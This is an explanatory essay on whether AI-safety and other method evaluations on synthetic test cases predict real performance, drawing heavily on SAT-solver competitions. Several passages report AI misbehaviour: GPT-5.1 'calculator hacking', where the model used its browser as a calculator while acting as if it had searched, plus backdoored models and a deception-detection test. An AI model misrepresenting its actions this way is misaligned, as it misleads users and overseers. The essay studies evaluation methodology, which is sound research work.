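# Do Results on Random and Synthetic Test Cases Predict How AI Safety Methods Work on Real Systems?

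## What a synthetic test result is asked to predict

AI safety methods are techniques for finding, preventing or limiting harmful behaviour in AI systems. Some search a trained model for hidden behaviours, some examine its internal workings (interpretability), and some train it to cope with unusual inputs (robustness). Researchers often test these methods on cases they make themselves. For example, they plant a flaw in a model and check whether the method finds it, or blur a photograph of a dog and check whether an image classifier still recognises the dog. A good score on such cases matters only to the extent that it predicts how well the method works on systems people use.

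An *instance* is one concrete test case, such as a formula, an image, a trained model or an environment in which an AI system acts. An instance is *synthetic* if someone made it for testing, and *real* if it arose from actual use or ordinary training. A result *transfers* when it holds on one class of instances and also on another. Much of the best evidence about transfer comes from outside AI safety, because researchers who test optimisation software were already arguing about it in the 1990s, and those who test image classifiers and robots have since measured it.

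### From random to real

Random instances, which a researcher draws from a simple, fully specified probability distribution, are at the artificial end of the scale. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that had learned nothing, because their weights, the numbers that training normally sets, were drawn from a bell curve. They estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it. This is of interest for safety because ordinary sampling is likely to miss rare catastrophes, and the method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer.

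Designed instances contain something the researcher put there on purpose. The usual example in AI safety is a model with a backdoor (or trojan), a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase.

Semi-synthetic test cases keep part of a real case and vary the rest. In *Experimental Evaluation of Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, Rardin and Uzsoy (2001) recommended keeping the depots and customers of an actual delivery network and changing the customers' demands at random. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did something similar for safety in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a candidate model write the next reply.

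OpenAI's traffic also provides a real example, which nobody planted. In ordinary use of ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI named this behaviour "calculator hacking".

*Structure* tends to increase along this scale, meaning regularities that a method can exploit and that simple random sampling would almost never produce. Rardin and Uzsoy give an example without it, using the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The obvious way to generate a test case is to draw every distance between two cities independently, say from 0 to 20. With 5,000 cities, the average tour then has length 50,000 and a standard deviation of only about 408, so nearly all possible tours have lengths within 3% of that average. On a real map, two cities that are both close to a third are also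 close to each other, but independently drawn distances don't follow this pattern. Rardin and Uzsoy suggest placing points at random in space and measuring the distances between them, which preserves the pattern while keeping the test cases random.

*Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) makes the same point about SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical formulas. It reports that some structures that occur in practice and strongly affect performance hardly ever occur in random problems, so even a large set of random problems may contain none of them.

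### Why researchers build test cases

The first attraction of synthetic tests is *ground truth*, the correct answer about an instance. Whoever planted a backdoor knows that it is there and what triggers it, and so can mark a detector right or wrong. Researchers often lack that knowledge about real systems, and may lack it entirely for some of the behaviours that worry them most. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of AI systems that they can confidently label as strategically deceptive, meaning systems that systematically try to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Apparent lies from actual use do not fill the gap, because they may have many other explanations.

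The person who builds a test case knows what went into it, but that may not be enough to justify its label. In one test that Smith and colleagues examined, the model plays a secret service agent who must answer the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, along with stage directions about posture and facial expression, as in a short story. The test would count this reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. They have the same doubt about backdoored models, whose behavior may be closer to a reflex. A planted trigger therefore gives reliable ground truth for testing a trigger detector, but much weaker ground truth for testing a deception detector.

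Researchers also use synthetic tests because real data is scarce. Rardin and Uzsoy observe that experimenters can rarely get more than a few real data sets, since owners guard them and collecting new ones is slow, whereas a generator produces a new instance with every random seed. In robotics, real tests can also be dangerous, so it is safer to start with a substitute for a human hand when testing whether a robot will strike a hand in its way.

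Synthetic instances also give researchers control. Real instances differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to tell why a method succeeds on one and fails on another. Hooker proposed generating sets of problems that differ in one factor, such as size, while the others stay fixed. He was blunt that the purpose of this is explanation and that random generation cannot produce realistic problems. Language-model researchers work in a similar way with *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), one such model learns only from conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it, and the test is whether it also confirms wrong answers. But the *recipe*, the full set of choices by which someone builds the instances, can itself shape the result. *How to train your model organism*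 (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results on model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on how the organisms were trained.

Rardin and Uzsoy defend synthetic test cases by comparing them to the fruit flies and mice used in early medical research. These animals are cheaper and quicker to study than people, and raise fewer ethical problems. The comparison is fair, but it depends on biologists' long experience of which animal findings hold up in patients. Most AI safety tests do not yet have a comparable track record.

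### Four predictions

A synthetic test result can be used to predict at least four things about real systems. The first is the *level* of performance, such as a detector catching 90% of backdoors. The second is a *ranking*, such as one detector beating another. The third is the *effect of an intervention*, such as changing only a training step, a search setting or the version of the model. The fourth is a *kind of failure* that will occur, without predicting how often.

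Different users of test results need different items from this list. An engineer choosing between two detectors can use scores that are far too high, as long as the better detector still scores higher. A company deciding how many staff will review the alarms needs the level of the scores to be accurate. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues more generally that a measurement supports an inference only together with assumptions, and that each inference needs its own. Evidence that supports one of the four items may therefore leave the others unsupported.

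### How to measure agreement

Most transfer studies use a correlation to summarise how well synthetic scores match real ones. *Pearson correlation* measures how closely a plot of real scores against synthetic ones follows a straight line. It runs from −1 to +1, where +1 means a perfect rising line and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose three methods score 20%, 40% and 60% on synthetic instances and 60%, 70% and 80% on real ones. The Pearson correlation is 1, even though each synthetic score is 20 to 40 points below the real one.

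*Rank correlation* compares only the order of the scores. Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version counts the pairs of methods that both tests put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both are +1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Li and colleagues, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), point out that a simulator can be useful for choosing between robot control programs if it ranks them correctly, even when its scores have no linear relationship to their real performance. They also note that rank correlation treats a swap of two nearly equal programs like a swap of a good one and a bad one. Their alternative, the mean maximum rank violation, weights each swap by the difference in the two programs' real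 performance and is 0 when there are no harmful swaps.

For detectors, the usual figure is *ROC-AUC*, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a detector scores three backdoored synthetic models 90, 60 and 40, and two clean ones 50 and 10, it orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the corresponding real models all scored 50 points higher for some irrelevant reason, the ROC-AUC would still be 0.83, but an alarm threshold of 55, which produced no false alarms on the synthetic models, would flag every clean real one. A ROC-AUC carried over from synthetic to real models is therefore evidence only about ordering, and whoever deploys the detector has to set the threshold again.

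### When one prediction holds and another fails

Level changes most easily of the four, even between two sets of real instances. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that was long the standard test for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set by following the original procedure. Models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs, as Freiesleben and Zezulka report, but their ranking largely stayed the same. In one version of the new test, none of the thirteen best models moved by more than one place.

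Synthetic tests can rank systems correctly while getting their scores wrong, and the scores can be too high or too low, so a reader cannot correct them with a standard discount. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used a video-generating model to predict how eight versions of a robot control program would do on five tasks, and checked the predictions in more than 1,600 trials on physical robots. The predicted success rates were too low, but the predicted ranking of the eight versions was accurate. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested systems that answer questions by retrieving documents and passing them to a language model. The systems' scores on machine-written questions were too high.

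Rankings are more reliable, though this depends on what is being ranked. When van Elburg and colleagues varied only the retrieval settings, the systems ranked similarly on machine-written and human-written questions. When they varied the language model, the two rankings agreed poorly and were sometimes negatively correlated. They suspect a mismatch between the two sets of questions and a stylistic bias towards certain models; GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions and was also one of the models compared. Each comparison included only four or five systems, so the correlations are rough, but the contrast appeared across several data sets.

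How well a test result predicts real performance also depends on which real cases it is meant to predict. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) compared image models on three collections of video from swallowed capsule cameras. The models' ranking on the first collection closely matched their ranking on the second but only weakly matched their ranking on the third. One model ranked eighth on the first collection and second on the next, so anyone who kept only the top few would have dropped it. Agreement between real collections is also a sensible standard for judging how well a synthetic test agrees with them. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic test for sorting library texts by subject, had rank correlations of 0.877 and 0.777 with two natural collections on an early panel of models. The natural collections had a rank correlation of 0.958 with each other, though on a later, larger panel.

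An intervention can look useful on synthetic test cases but not help on real ones. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) gives an example from document search. Hybrid search, which adds keyword matching to a search by meaning, helps more when questions are long and full of keywords. Synthetic questions can be like this, so testing on them can favour hybrid search. On the short questions that people actually typed, it added delay without any practical benefit.

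The OpenAI study gives the clearest example of a test that predicted a kind of failure but not its rate. Its simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, according to a retrospective check by Williams and colleagues. But for GPT-5.4 it forecast 1.7 instances of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Across 60 forecasts of how often a given misbehaviour would occur after a release, predicted and actual rates still had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, because the rates spanned such a wide range that one large miss barely affected it. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for a test made of deliberately difficult prompts.

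A synthetic test can reveal a kind of failure that also occurs in real systems. In the robot study, the simulated robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. The team then reproduced the behaviour with physical props, and one reproduction is enough to establish that the failure is real. Finding no failures in a synthetic test is much weaker evidence that none exist. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance of seeing it even once is about one in ten.

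### Two methods and one average

Two methods can have the same overall score but perform very differently on each type of instance. Suppose method A succeeds on 90% of random instances and 20% of structured ones, while method B succeeds on 30% of random instances and 80% of structured ones. Both would score 55% on a test set that is half random and half structured.

| Share of random instances in the test | Method A | Method B |
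|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 30% |
| 80% | 76% | 40% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 20% | 34% | 70% |
| 0% | 20% | 80% |

The methods tie only when the mix is even, and each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of random instances moves the gap by twelve points in A's favour. The methods are the same in every row, so whoever assembled the test set determined the winner by choosing the mix, perhaps without knowing it.

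The tie at 55% is also misleading. In a hundred instances from the even mix, each method fails 45 times, but 40 of A's failures are on structured instances, compared with 10 of B's. If A's developers raised its success on random instances from 90% to 100%, its score on the even mix would rise to 60% and put it ahead of B, but it would work no better for a user whose cases are all structured.

A headline score therefore depends on both the method and the chosen mix of test instances. It predicts real performance only if that mix matches the mix in use, which is usually unknown for a new safety method. Separate scores for each class of instance let readers apply their own weights, but readers still have to ask whether the structured instances in the test share the structure of the real ones, since B's 80% may be specific to the way the test instances were generated.

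## Finding the structure a method depends on: SAT solvers

SAT solvers are a real counterpart to the imaginary methods A and B. Some do well on random formulas and badly on formulas from industry, and others do the opposite. Researchers have held competitions between solvers since the early 1990s and understand how they work well enough to explain much of the difference.

### What a SAT solver does

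The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) asks whether some choice of true or false for each *variable* makes a whole formula true. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, a *clause* joins literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". Every clause therefore needs at least one true literal. Here is a small example:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or z)

Setting x and z to true satisfies all three clauses, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding a fourth clause, (not z), makes it unsatisfiable. Now z must be false, so the second and third clauses force x and y to be false, and the first clause fails.

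Trying every assignment takes too long for large formulas, since n variables have 2ⁿ assignments, and nobody has found a method that is fast on every formula. Even so, engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check hardware and software. For example, to check that two circuit designs behave identically, an engineer writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes their outputs differ. If a solver proves the formula unsatisfiable, the designs are equivalent.

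### Random formulas and where they are hardest

In random k-SAT, a generator builds each clause by picking k variables at random and negating each with probability 1/2. The main setting is the number of clauses per variable. Nearly every formula is satisfiable when this ratio is low, and nearly none is when it is high.

A short calculation shows roughly where the change comes for k = 3. A random assignment satisfies a three-literal clause with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations makes all three literals false. With n variables and m clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. Above about 5.19 clauses per variable, this number approaches zero as the formula grows, so nearly all large formulas must be unsatisfiable. The actual threshold is lower, because just below 5.19 a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions raise the average while most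 have none. Balint, Belov and colleagues, in *Overview and Analysis of the SAT Challenge 2012 Solver Competition*, give the best estimate for large formulas as 4.267 clauses per variable for k = 3, rising to 87.79 for k = 7.

Random formulas are hardest near this threshold. Well below it, formulas have many solutions, and well above it, the extra clauses make contradictions easier to derive. Researchers can generate as many formulas as they need and control their difficulty with two numbers, which helps explain why random k-SAT became a standard test.

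### Clause learning needs short proofs

Solvers based on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) do best on almost all formulas from industry. They build an assignment one variable at a time:

1. The solver picks a variable and guesses its value.
2. It works out the consequences. If every literal in a clause but one is false, the remaining literal must be true, and setting it may force further values. This step is *unit propagation*.
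3. If all the literals in some clause become false, the solver traces the forced values back to a combination of assignments that cannot hold together. It adds a new clause that rules this combination out.
4. It undoes its guesses back to a point where the new clause forces a value, and carries on from there.

Suppose a formula contains (not a or not b or c) and (not a or not b or not c). The solver guesses that a is true, makes fifty unrelated guesses, and then guesses that b is true. The two clauses now require c to be both true and false. The solver adds the clause (not a or not b), undoes every guess it made after a, and sets b to false. As long as it keeps the new clause, it will not make a and b both true again. The search ends when every clause holds, or when a conflict arises that depends on no guesses, which proves the formula unsatisfiable.

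The new clause in this example follows by *resolution*, a rule that takes (A or c) and (B or not c) and concludes (A or B). Every clause that a basic CDCL solver learns follows from earlier clauses by resolution. Running the solver on an unsatisfiable formula therefore amounts to building a resolution proof, so the solver cannot finish in fewer steps than the shortest such proof.

In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that, for random formulas with a fixed and sufficiently high number of clauses per variable, the shortest resolution proof of unsatisfiability almost always grows exponentially with the number of variables. Later work extended the result to every fixed ratio above the threshold. Proofs are this long, roughly, because any small group of clauses in a large random formula is satisfiable on its own. A contradiction has to draw on a large share of the formula, so the proof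 must include very long clauses. A clause with w literals excludes only one assignment in 2ʷ, so the proof needs a great many of them. A CDCL solver cannot avoid this limit by guessing better.

Formulas from industry can have short proofs, so the limit need not affect them. Balint and colleagues report that all 20 solvers in a 2010 contest failed on a software verification formula with 153,834 variables and 459,965 clauses, but that in the 2012 competition a CDCL solver proved it unsatisfiable in 233 seconds. The random 3-SAT formulas at the threshold in the 2012 competition had 2,000 variables, because the organisers wanted formulas that the previous year's best solvers could still manage. Unlike the verification formula, these random formulas were all satisfiable, and they were mainly a task for local search. The organisers had left out unsatisfiable random formulas because few solvers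 could handle them and there had been little progress.

### Local search needs repairs that stay local

Local search solvers start by giving every variable a value, usually at random, which leaves some clauses false. They then pick a variable, often from a false clause, and flip its value. They usually choose a flip that reduces the number of false clauses or makes few true clauses false, but sometimes they flip at random to avoid getting stuck. They repeat this until every clause is true or time runs out. They cannot prove a formula unsatisfiable, because failing to find a solution does not show that none exists.

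Local search suits random formulas. Near the threshold for k = 3, a variable appears in about 13 clauses on average, so a flip has a limited effect, and the number of false clauses is a fairly good guide to progress. In a formula that describes a circuit, changing one input may require changes to a long chain of gates that depend on it, and every assignment in between leaves some clauses false. Local search has to make these changes one flip at a time, while unit propagation follows the whole chain at once.

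### What the competitions found

The 2012 competition had separate tracks for random formulas, application formulas (from uses such as hardware checking and planning), and "hard combinatorial" formulas (which included puzzles and mathematical problems). Each track had 600 formulas, with a limit of 900 seconds per formula. The counts of solved formulas in the table come from SAT Challenge 2012's *Results*. A dash means the solver did not run in that track.

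| Solver | Type | Random | Hard combinatorial | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCASat | Local search | 423 | 184 | – |
| Sparrow2011 | Local search | 303 | 217 | – |
| EagleUP | Local search | 283 | 34 | – |
| sattime2012 | Local search | 269 | 243 | – |
| march | Lookahead | – | 217 | 37 |
| Lingeling | CDCL | – | 333 | 467 |
| glucose | CDCL | – | – | 475 |
| SATzilla2012 ALL | Chooses among solvers | 306 | 473 | 515 |

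The march solver, which tries out the consequences of each possible guess before choosing one, had repeatedly dominated earlier contests on unsatisfiable random formulas. On the application formulas, it came last of 28 solvers, solving 37. Its record on random formulas would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a solver for checking chips.

CCASat won the random track by about 100 formulas but came 34th of 35 in the hard combinatorial track. Part of that fall is unrelated to structure. Every formula in the random track was satisfiable, but only 368 in the hard combinatorial track were known to be, and CCASat uses local search, which cannot solve the others. CCASat solved 70% of the random formulas and about half of the combinatorial ones known to be satisfiable, a much smaller drop than its ranking suggests.

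Comparing local search solvers only with each other removes this problem, because none of them can solve unsatisfiable formulas. Eight of them ran in both tracks, and the Spearman correlation between their two rankings is −0.02. A solver's rank on random formulas therefore did not predict its rank on designed ones, even within one family of methods. The sample is small, and some of the solvers are versions of the same program, but the correlation is far below the near-perfect agreement that would justify choosing a solver by its score on random formulas.

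No solver built on a single method entered both the random and the application tracks in 2012. The developers had already specialised, so the competition could not measure how badly CCASat would have done on application formulas or glucose on random ones. The pattern was the same in 2016, when no solver placed in the top three of both the random track and the main track, which combined application and designed formulas (Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo, 2017, *SAT Competition 2016*). The top three solved 203, 202 and 201 of 500 formulas in the main track, and 95, 89 and 88 of 240 in the random track.

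Some results did not even transfer from one set of random formulas to another. Earlier competitions had mostly used clauses of three, five or seven literals. When the 2012 organisers added lengths four and six, some solvers did poorly on the even lengths. Balint and colleagues suspect that their developers had tuned them to the settings of earlier competitions rather than to random formulas in general.

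The random track had the most repeatable results. Balint and colleagues re-ranked the solvers 1,000 times, each time using a random 300 of the 600 formulas in each track. CCASat came first on random formulas every time, and the rest of the ranking hardly changed. In the application track, solvers outside the top few often changed places. The random track was probably more stable because random formulas are very similar to each other. Resampling only shows how solvers would rank on more formulas of the same kind, so a stable ranking can still be useless for predicting performance elsewhere.

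Tests on real formulas can also be unfair. The 2012 organisers had used five earlier solvers to judge which application formulas were suitably difficult. This favoured one of the five, a 2011 version of lingeling, which did surprisingly well as an unranked reference. Its score would have put it fourth, but it fell to about tenth when the organisers removed 100 formulas to even out the five solvers' scores.

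Since then the main competition has moved away from random formulas. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes seven tracks, none for random formulas, and says the main track used "structured, non-random benchmarks". The 2025 competition had a main track and a parallel track. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that AE-Kissat-MAB won the main track by solving 327 of 400 formulas. It also came first on the satisfiable formulas, but CaDiCaL-SC2025 came first on the unsatisfiable ones. The 2026 competition also has no random track. Its *Competition Tracks* page lists main, experimental, parallel and cloud tracks, with separate awards for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers.

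SAT researchers could do this because ground truth is easy to get even for real formulas, whereas it is often missing for real AI systems. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by substituting it into the formula. When a main-track solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, it must also supply a proof, which a separate program checks. Developers who enter the competition must also submit new formulas.

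### Measuring structure with modularity

"Structure" explains little unless someone can measure it. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) measures it by turning each formula into a network. Each variable is a point, and a line connects two variables if they appear in the same clause. Every clause contributes a total weight of 1, shared equally among its lines, so long clauses do not dominate.

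They then looked for *communities*, groups of variables with many connections inside the group and few to the outside. *Modularity*, written Q, measures how clear these groups are:

Q = Σᵢ (eᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the share of all connection weight that lies inside community i, and aᵢ is the share of all line ends that belong to its variables. The term aᵢ² is the share that would fall inside the community if the lines connected points at random. If a formula has ten communities of equal weight and 90% of its connection weight lies inside them, Q is 0.9 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.8. A formula's modularity is the highest Q that any grouping gives. Finding the best grouping is a hard problem, so Ansótegui and colleagues used a fast method that gives a lower bound on the modularity.

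In formulas from the 2013 SAT competition, average modularity was 0.87 for planning, 0.89 for scheduling, and 0.97 for one family from hardware checking. Values above 0.7 are rare in other kinds of network. Random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold had values between 0.15 and 0.19. One family of cryptographic formulas had a modularity of only 0.24, so formulas from real applications do not always have this kind of structure. Random formulas with only one clause per variable reached 0.49, because they break up into many small unconnected pieces.

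Running a CDCL solver changes the communities. Ansótegui and colleagues let a solver run for up to 100,000 conflicts, added the clauses it had learned to the original formula, and measured modularity again. When they kept the original grouping, modularity fell sharply. For one family of packing problems, it fell from 0.94 to 0.27 after 1,000 conflicts and to 0.13 after 100,000. When they looked for a new grouping, it fell only to 0.88. The formula still had clear communities, but different ones, because learned clauses tend to connect variables from different original groups. A solver that used communities to guide its search would therefore have to recompute them as it ran. Scheduling formulas kept much more of their original grouping, so the size of the effect depends on the application.

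This work shows a strong association between modularity and the formulas on which CDCL does well, and later studies also found a correlation with running time. But this doesn't show that modularity makes a formula easy. For example, twenty hard random formulas of equal size that share no variables can be joined into one. Treating each as a community gives a modularity of at least 1 − 20 × (1/20)² = 0.95, but a solver still has to refute at least one of the hard formulas to refute the whole. This is a problem for generators that try to imitate industrial formulas by matching their modularity.

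Solvers can also exploit symmetry. If a schedule has five identical machines, swapping two of them changes nothing important, but an ordinary solver may have to rule out every equivalent arrangement separately. *Symmetry breaking* adds clauses that rule out all but one or a few of these arrangements in advance. In 2016 Balyo and colleagues observed that top solvers rarely used it, although a solver that did had just won a track of new benchmarks, solving 178 formulas to the runner-up's 162. In 2026 satsuma-iter+kissat, which combines the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma with a CDCL solver, won the main track with 276 formulas solved, according to *Our FLoC 2026* by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes (2026). Large random formulas contain next to no symmetry, so a test on them would have shown almost no benefit from this technique.

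### Changing the presentation but not the problem

Measuring a property shows where it occurs, but to find out whether a solver uses it, a researcher can remove it and see whether the solver's performance changes. Variable names and clause order, for example, do not affect whether a formula is satisfiable or how modular it is. They may still help a solver, because the person who wrote the formula probably numbered related variables close together.

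Organisers shuffled formulas in this way for the 2003 competition and found that the same solver could take a very different amount of time on the original and the shuffled version. In 2004, solvers did worse on shuffled industrial formulas, possibly because they made their first guesses in the order the variables were numbered. Early solvers also tended to guess "false" first, which suited the way people usually write formulas, and shuffling took that advantage away. Organisers later stopped shuffling because they doubted it was a fair way to test solvers on industrial formulas.

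In *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, Biere and Heule (2019) repeated the experiment with modern solvers. They renumbered variables, reordered clauses and swapped variables with their negations. They could limit these changes, for example by moving each clause only within a window of 10% of the list. They ran seven solvers on 849 formulas, each in its original form and 19 scrambled versions, which took more than 12 years of computing time.

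Most kinds of scrambling made solvers slower, but some made them faster. On the 2017 competition formulas, glucose41 solved 171 in their original form and 10 more when their clauses moved within the 10% window. Maplelcm solved 208 originally and 204 on average across all versions. In every version, maplelcm came first and gluvc came last. Every solver's average rank was less than one place from its original rank.

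The ranking was less stable when the top solvers were close. On the application formulas from 2016, cadical solved 154 in their original form and maplelcm solved 152. On average across all versions, maplelcm solved 147 and cadical 146. Biere and Heule suggest that the solvers may have been less robust on these formulas because their developers had used them for tuning, though they accept that this could be a coincidence.

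Many papers present a gain of ten solved formulas as evidence that a new technique works, but in this experiment glucose41 gained as much from a change that carries no information about the problem. Biere and Heule therefore propose comparing a new technique with several scrambled runs of the old solver. Safety researchers could similarly retrain test models with new random seeds, or reword prompts without changing their meaning, before crediting a small gain to the method.

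### Choosing a solver for each formula

If different solvers suit different formulas, it may be better to choose a solver for each formula than to look for the best single solver. John Rice described this kind of choice in 1976 as the *algorithm selection problem*. The problem is to find a rule that uses measurable features of an instance to choose, from a given set, the algorithm likely to perform best on it.

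SATzilla, developed by Lin Xu, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos, Kevin Leyton-Brown and others, applies this idea to SAT. It measures features such as the formula's size, properties of its network of variables and clauses, and the behaviour of short trial runs. The 2012 version used these features to predict which solver in each pair would do better, then ran the solver predicted to win the most comparisons. Its models were trained on past results, with more weight on cases where the wrong choice would waste a lot of time.

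In the 2012 application track, a version of SATzilla trained for application formulas solved 531 of them, compared with 475 for glucose, the best single-method solver. Picking the fastest entrant for each formula in hindsight would have solved 568, so SATzilla closed about 60% of the gap between glucose and that upper limit. In the hard combinatorial track, the version of SATzilla specialised for that track solved 476 formulas, compared with 367 for the best single-method solver. The general version, trained on all three kinds of formula, did only slightly worse than the specialised versions in every track.

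On random formulas, however, CCASat beat SATzilla by 423 to 321. A selector can choose only from the solvers it contains, and entrants could not include that year's new rivals. A selector also needs past instances similar enough to the next one, with known results for every candidate method. SAT researchers have thousands of these instances, but a safety researcher with a new kind of model may have none.

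A selector may also rely on a feature that has more to do with the test than with the problem. The 2012 entrant pfolioUZK chose its solvers partly by checking whether all clauses in a formula had the same length. In a competition, this check identifies random formulas almost perfectly, because generators of random k-SAT make every clause the same length. But it does little to explain why a formula is hard, and it would miss random formulas with mixed clause lengths.

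### The question for a safety method

The same kind of analysis can start before anyone has a real test case. Suppose a backdoor detector searches for the smallest change to an input that flips a classifier's answer. We can tell from its steps that it relies on the trigger being small, much as CDCL relies on the existence of a short proof. The researcher can then make the trigger larger while keeping its effect the same, and see whether the detector still finds it. If it doesn't, a high score on small planted triggers predicts success only on real backdoors with small triggers, no matter how many test models the score covers. A safety researcher should therefore ask which property of the instances the method uses, and whether real instances have it, before asking whether the test set is realistic in general.

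## Checking a generator that claims to be realistic

Industrial formulas are scarce and random ones lack structure, so researchers can compromise by generating random formulas with structure built in. They can then produce as many instances as they want and control the amount of structure. But a generator copies only the structure its designers thought to measure, and it may add patterns that nobody intended.

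### Adding communities to random formulas

Giráldez-Cru and Levy, in *A Modularity-Based Random SAT Instances Generator* (2015), proposed the *community attachment* model, which adds communities to random k-SAT. The user chooses the number of variables n, the number of clauses m, the clause length k, the number of communities c and a target modularity Q. The generator splits the variables into c equal communities and then draws each clause independently:

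1. With probability P = Q + 1/c, it picks one community at random and takes all k variables from it.
2. Otherwise, it picks k different communities and takes one variable from each.
3. It negates each chosen variable with probability 1/2.

The 1/c offsets the term that modularity subtracts. On average, a share P of the connection weight lies inside communities, and each community has 1/c of the line ends. This grouping therefore has modularity P − c × (1/c)² = P − 1/c, which is Q. With 40 communities and a target of 0.9, P is 0.925, so on average 37 of every 40 clauses stay inside one community.

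Giráldez-Cru and Levy then ran two solvers on 200 formulas at each of five levels of modularity, with a limit of three hours per formula. The solvers were glucose, a CDCL solver, and march, the lookahead solver that had done badly on application formulas in 2012. At a modularity of 0.9, glucose solved every formula and march only a few. At 0.5, march was about as fast as glucose or faster. At 0.3, march solved every formula and glucose only a few. The same reversal occurs between industrial and random formulas.

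The formulas also differed in size, from 5,000 variables at a modularity of 0.9 to 600 at 0.5 and 0.3, so the experiment doesn't show how much modularity alone speeds up a solver. But size cannot explain why glucose was competitive at 0.5 and failed on most formulas at 0.3.

### Formulas with communities can still be hard

The model therefore reproduces a ranking of two solvers, but its formulas can still be hard for CDCL. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves this for the case where the number of clauses grows in proportion to n and the number of communities grows more slowly than n^(1/10). As n grows, almost every unsatisfiable formula from the model then requires an exponentially long resolution proof, so CDCL takes exponential time on these formulas, even when they are highly modular.

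The proof starts from an ordinary random formula with slightly more than c^(k−1) times as many clauses as needed, where c is the number of communities and k is the number of literals per clause. For ten communities and three-literal clauses, that is about 100 times as many. Mull and colleagues then discard clauses by a rule that leaves a formula with exactly the distribution of the community attachment model. In a large random formula, no small set of variables contains many clauses, and discarding clauses cannot change that. This sparseness makes proofs of unsatisfiability long, as it does for ordinary random formulas. If there are too many communities, the starting formula is so dense that the argument fails.

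The theorem allows any fixed number of communities, such as 40, but does not cover very small communities. When communities have only about log n variables, one of them will probably contain a contradiction with a short proof. *A Model of Random Industrial SAT* (Barak-Pelleg, Berend and Saunders, 2019) studies a more general version of the model. If communities have a fixed size and a fixed share of clauses take three variables from one community, large formulas are almost always unsatisfiable once the number of clauses grows faster than n^(7/8), so the threshold in clauses per variable is zero. A careless choice of settings could therefore fill a test set with formulas that are unsatisfiable because of a trivial contradiction within one community.

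Formulas can also be practical to solve even if solving time grows exponentially. Mull and colleagues note that communities might reduce the solving time for a formula with n variables from, say, 2^(n^(1/2)) to 2^(n^(1/4)). For 10,000 variables, that would reduce the number of steps from 2¹⁰⁰ to 1,024. In their experiments with the CDCL solver MiniSat, running time grew exponentially with the size of the communities, but the total size of the formula mattered much less. With communities of about 270 variables, formulas with 165,000 variables took only about three times as long to solve as formulas with 3,000.

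Communities can help a solver a lot, but a formula can have them and still be hard. CDCL solvers handle many enormous industrial formulas, so these probably have some further structure that the model lacks. Ansótegui and colleagues mention one candidate, *scale-free* structure, in which a few variables occur very often and most occur rarely. *Locality in Random SAT Instances* (Giráldez-Cru and Levy, 2017) describes a generator that produces both scale-free structure and communities. Its formulas are more like industrial ones in these two measured respects, but there is no guarantee that these two are enough.

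### Learning the structure from real instances

A researcher can train a neural network on real formulas and have it generate similar ones, instead of choosing which statistics to match. *G2SAT* (2019) introduced the first deep generative model of this kind. Its formulas resemble the originals on many graph statistics and reproduce the ranking of solvers by running time. But *HardSATGEN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the originals take several hundred seconds to solve, the generated formulas typically take only seconds.

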